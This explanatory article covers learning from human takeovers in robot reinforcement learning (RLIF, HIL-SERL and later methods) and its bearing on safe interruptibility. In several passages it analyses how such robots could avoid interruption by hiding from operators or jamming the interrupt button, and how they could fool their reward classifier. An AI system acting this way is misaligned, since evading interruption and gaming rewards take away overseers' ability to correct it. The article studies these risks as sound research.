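In simulation, Luo and colleagues controlled when the expert stepped in. In the informative condition, the expert took control 95% of the time when its own action looked clearly better than the robot's, and 5% of the time otherwise. In the other condition, it took control at random. On a task of turning a pen in a robotic hand, the average score was 78 with informative takeovers and 35 with random ones. The table shows the scores for a simulated walking robot, on a scale where 100 is a very good walker.

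| Expert's own score | Robot's score with informative takeovers | Robot's score with random takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 |
| About 70 | 100 | 76 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 |

With informative takeovers, the robot learned to walk well even when the expert could barely walk. With random takeovers, it scored close to the expert, as if it had only copied the expert. This may be because steps the expert controls carry no penalty, which makes the expert's actions look good regardless of their quality. The pattern didn't hold on a hopping task, where the robot scored 75 with random takeovers from an expert who scored about 15.

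Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ min(shortfall of the judge, shortfall of the expert) + δε/(1 − γ)

The "judge" is the policy the expert has in mind when deciding whether to step in, and it can be much better than the expert's own control of the robot. δ is how much worse the robot's action must look before the expert reacts, and ε measures how often the robot's actions differ from the expert's. The proof assumes that the expert reacts to clearly worse actions more often than not, and that the expert's own actions would never warrant a takeover. The guarantee is weak if the expert's judgement is poor. In the walking task with the weakest expert, the score fell from 103 to 34 when the judge was poor as well.

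RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) learns from the fact that somebody intervened, which a safely interruptible agent must not do. Its off-policy update doesn't prevent this, because each takeover lowers the reward it learns from.

If people trained the warehouse robot this way and interrupted it only when it rained, it would give the same value, 0, to sorting forever, standing idle forever, and jamming the button before going out. People would also have to interrupt it for idling to teach it to work, and interrupt it before it reached the button every time it tried to jam it. In the peg task, the agent could not avoid interruption in these ways, because each attempt lasted at most five seconds and the operator watched all of it.

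RLIF penalises the takeover itself, so a robot can avoid the penalty by hiding from the operator. A robot with a belief about its reward would gain nothing by hiding if it treated takeovers as evidence about its actions and knew when the operator couldn't see it.

### Corrections as data

HIL-SERL, a system from the same Berkeley laboratory, learns from what people do during a takeover. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to train robot arms on tasks such as inserting computer memory and assembling a car dashboard. A takeover carries no penalty, and for most tasks the robot gets a reward only when a separate image classifier classifies the task as complete.

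When a person takes over, the system records the person's actions instead of the robot's. It stores these corrections in two collections, one for human demonstrations and one for the robot's recent experience, and draws half of each training batch from each collection. The robot's own actions go only into the second. Corrections therefore make up a larger share of the training batches than of the robot's operating time.

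HIL-SERL's update uses the same target as Safe Sarsa, with the next action drawn from the robot's own policy. When the log records the actions that were executed, a takeover should not teach the robot to avoid takeovers, at least in the tabular case that Orseau and Armstrong's proof covers.

| Task | Training time | Imitation of people | HIL-SERL without corrections | HIL-SERL with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
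| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 48% | 100% |
| Assembling a dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% | 100% |

The version without corrections started with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30, so the gain did not come simply from having more human data. HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on every task Luo and colleagues tried, with 100 test trials on nearly all of them. Most tasks took no more than 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt took six.

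Neural networks bring back some bias, but in the opposite direction. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, because the robot then overestimates the value of its situation, especially early in training. The network probably attributes part of the person's success to the robot's own actions. A robot with this bias might head for places where people usually finish the job.

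HIL-SERL's robot has no direct incentive to reduce takeovers without behaving better. The system's weak point is its reward classifier, which the robot could learn to fool. The system also can't use takeovers to learn that its reward is wrong. If people kept taking over because the arm inserted memory cards too roughly, the classifier would still reward every rough insertion that succeeded. The corrections would show the robot a gentler method, but the robot would have no reason to prefer it unless that method also succeeded more often.

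### Fewer takeovers and better robots

Researchers who build on HIL-SERL usually report the success rate and the share of steps under human control. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the share fell partly because they chose to step in less often as their robots improved, so it is easy to misread.

Counting successes that a person helped with can also make a robot look more capable than it is. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), which covers eight tasks, counts an episode as a success only if the robot finishes without any help. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes separate tests of its final policies on five tasks without human intervention. Such tests come close to measuring uninterrupted performance, while a success rate that includes assisted episodes is closer to a measure of performance under interruption.

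*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that, compared with HIL-SERL, its method raised the average success rate over five tasks from 58.0% to 82.5% and cut the share of human control from 47.1% to 32.3%. Average training time fell from 81 minutes to 63. On the hardest task, an assembly, the method reached 62.5% success after 122 minutes of training, compared with 10% for HIL-SERL after 140 minutes.

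Human intervention can also fall without success rising. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports that its full method raised average success by 8.6% and cut human interventions by 57% compared with HIL-SERL. But a variant of HIL-SERL in the same comparison cut the share of human control from 34.3% to 24.6% while average success went from 81% to 77%. Human control fell on all five tasks, and success rose on none. With 20 test episodes per task, the drop in success is only four episodes in a hundred, so it may be chance. Even so, the comparison shows that less human intervention is poor evidence that a robot has improved.

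Takeovers are also less reliable than most of these methods assume. *GAINS* (2026) notes that real interventions are often delayed, inconsistent or noisy. A delay matters most when a method uses the takeover itself as the reward signal. RLIF's robot arm took ten actions a second, so an operator who reacted half a second late would have penalized an action five steps after the mistake.

In some systems, a program now makes most corrections instead of a person. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot trained this way reached a 100% success rate at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks, after one human demonstration instead of 20. This suggests that corrections in such tasks help mainly by showing the robot where to explore. A program's interruption can't reveal a preference that nobody has written into the program.

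Automatic corrections also make the share of human control harder to interpret, because it can fall when another program takes over the person's work. The robot in *UniIntervene++* (2026) can switch between the learned policy and other automatic controllers, so the paper reports how long each is in control and tests the learned policy at several points during training. People can still override the robot at any time, as a safety layer outside the learning system.
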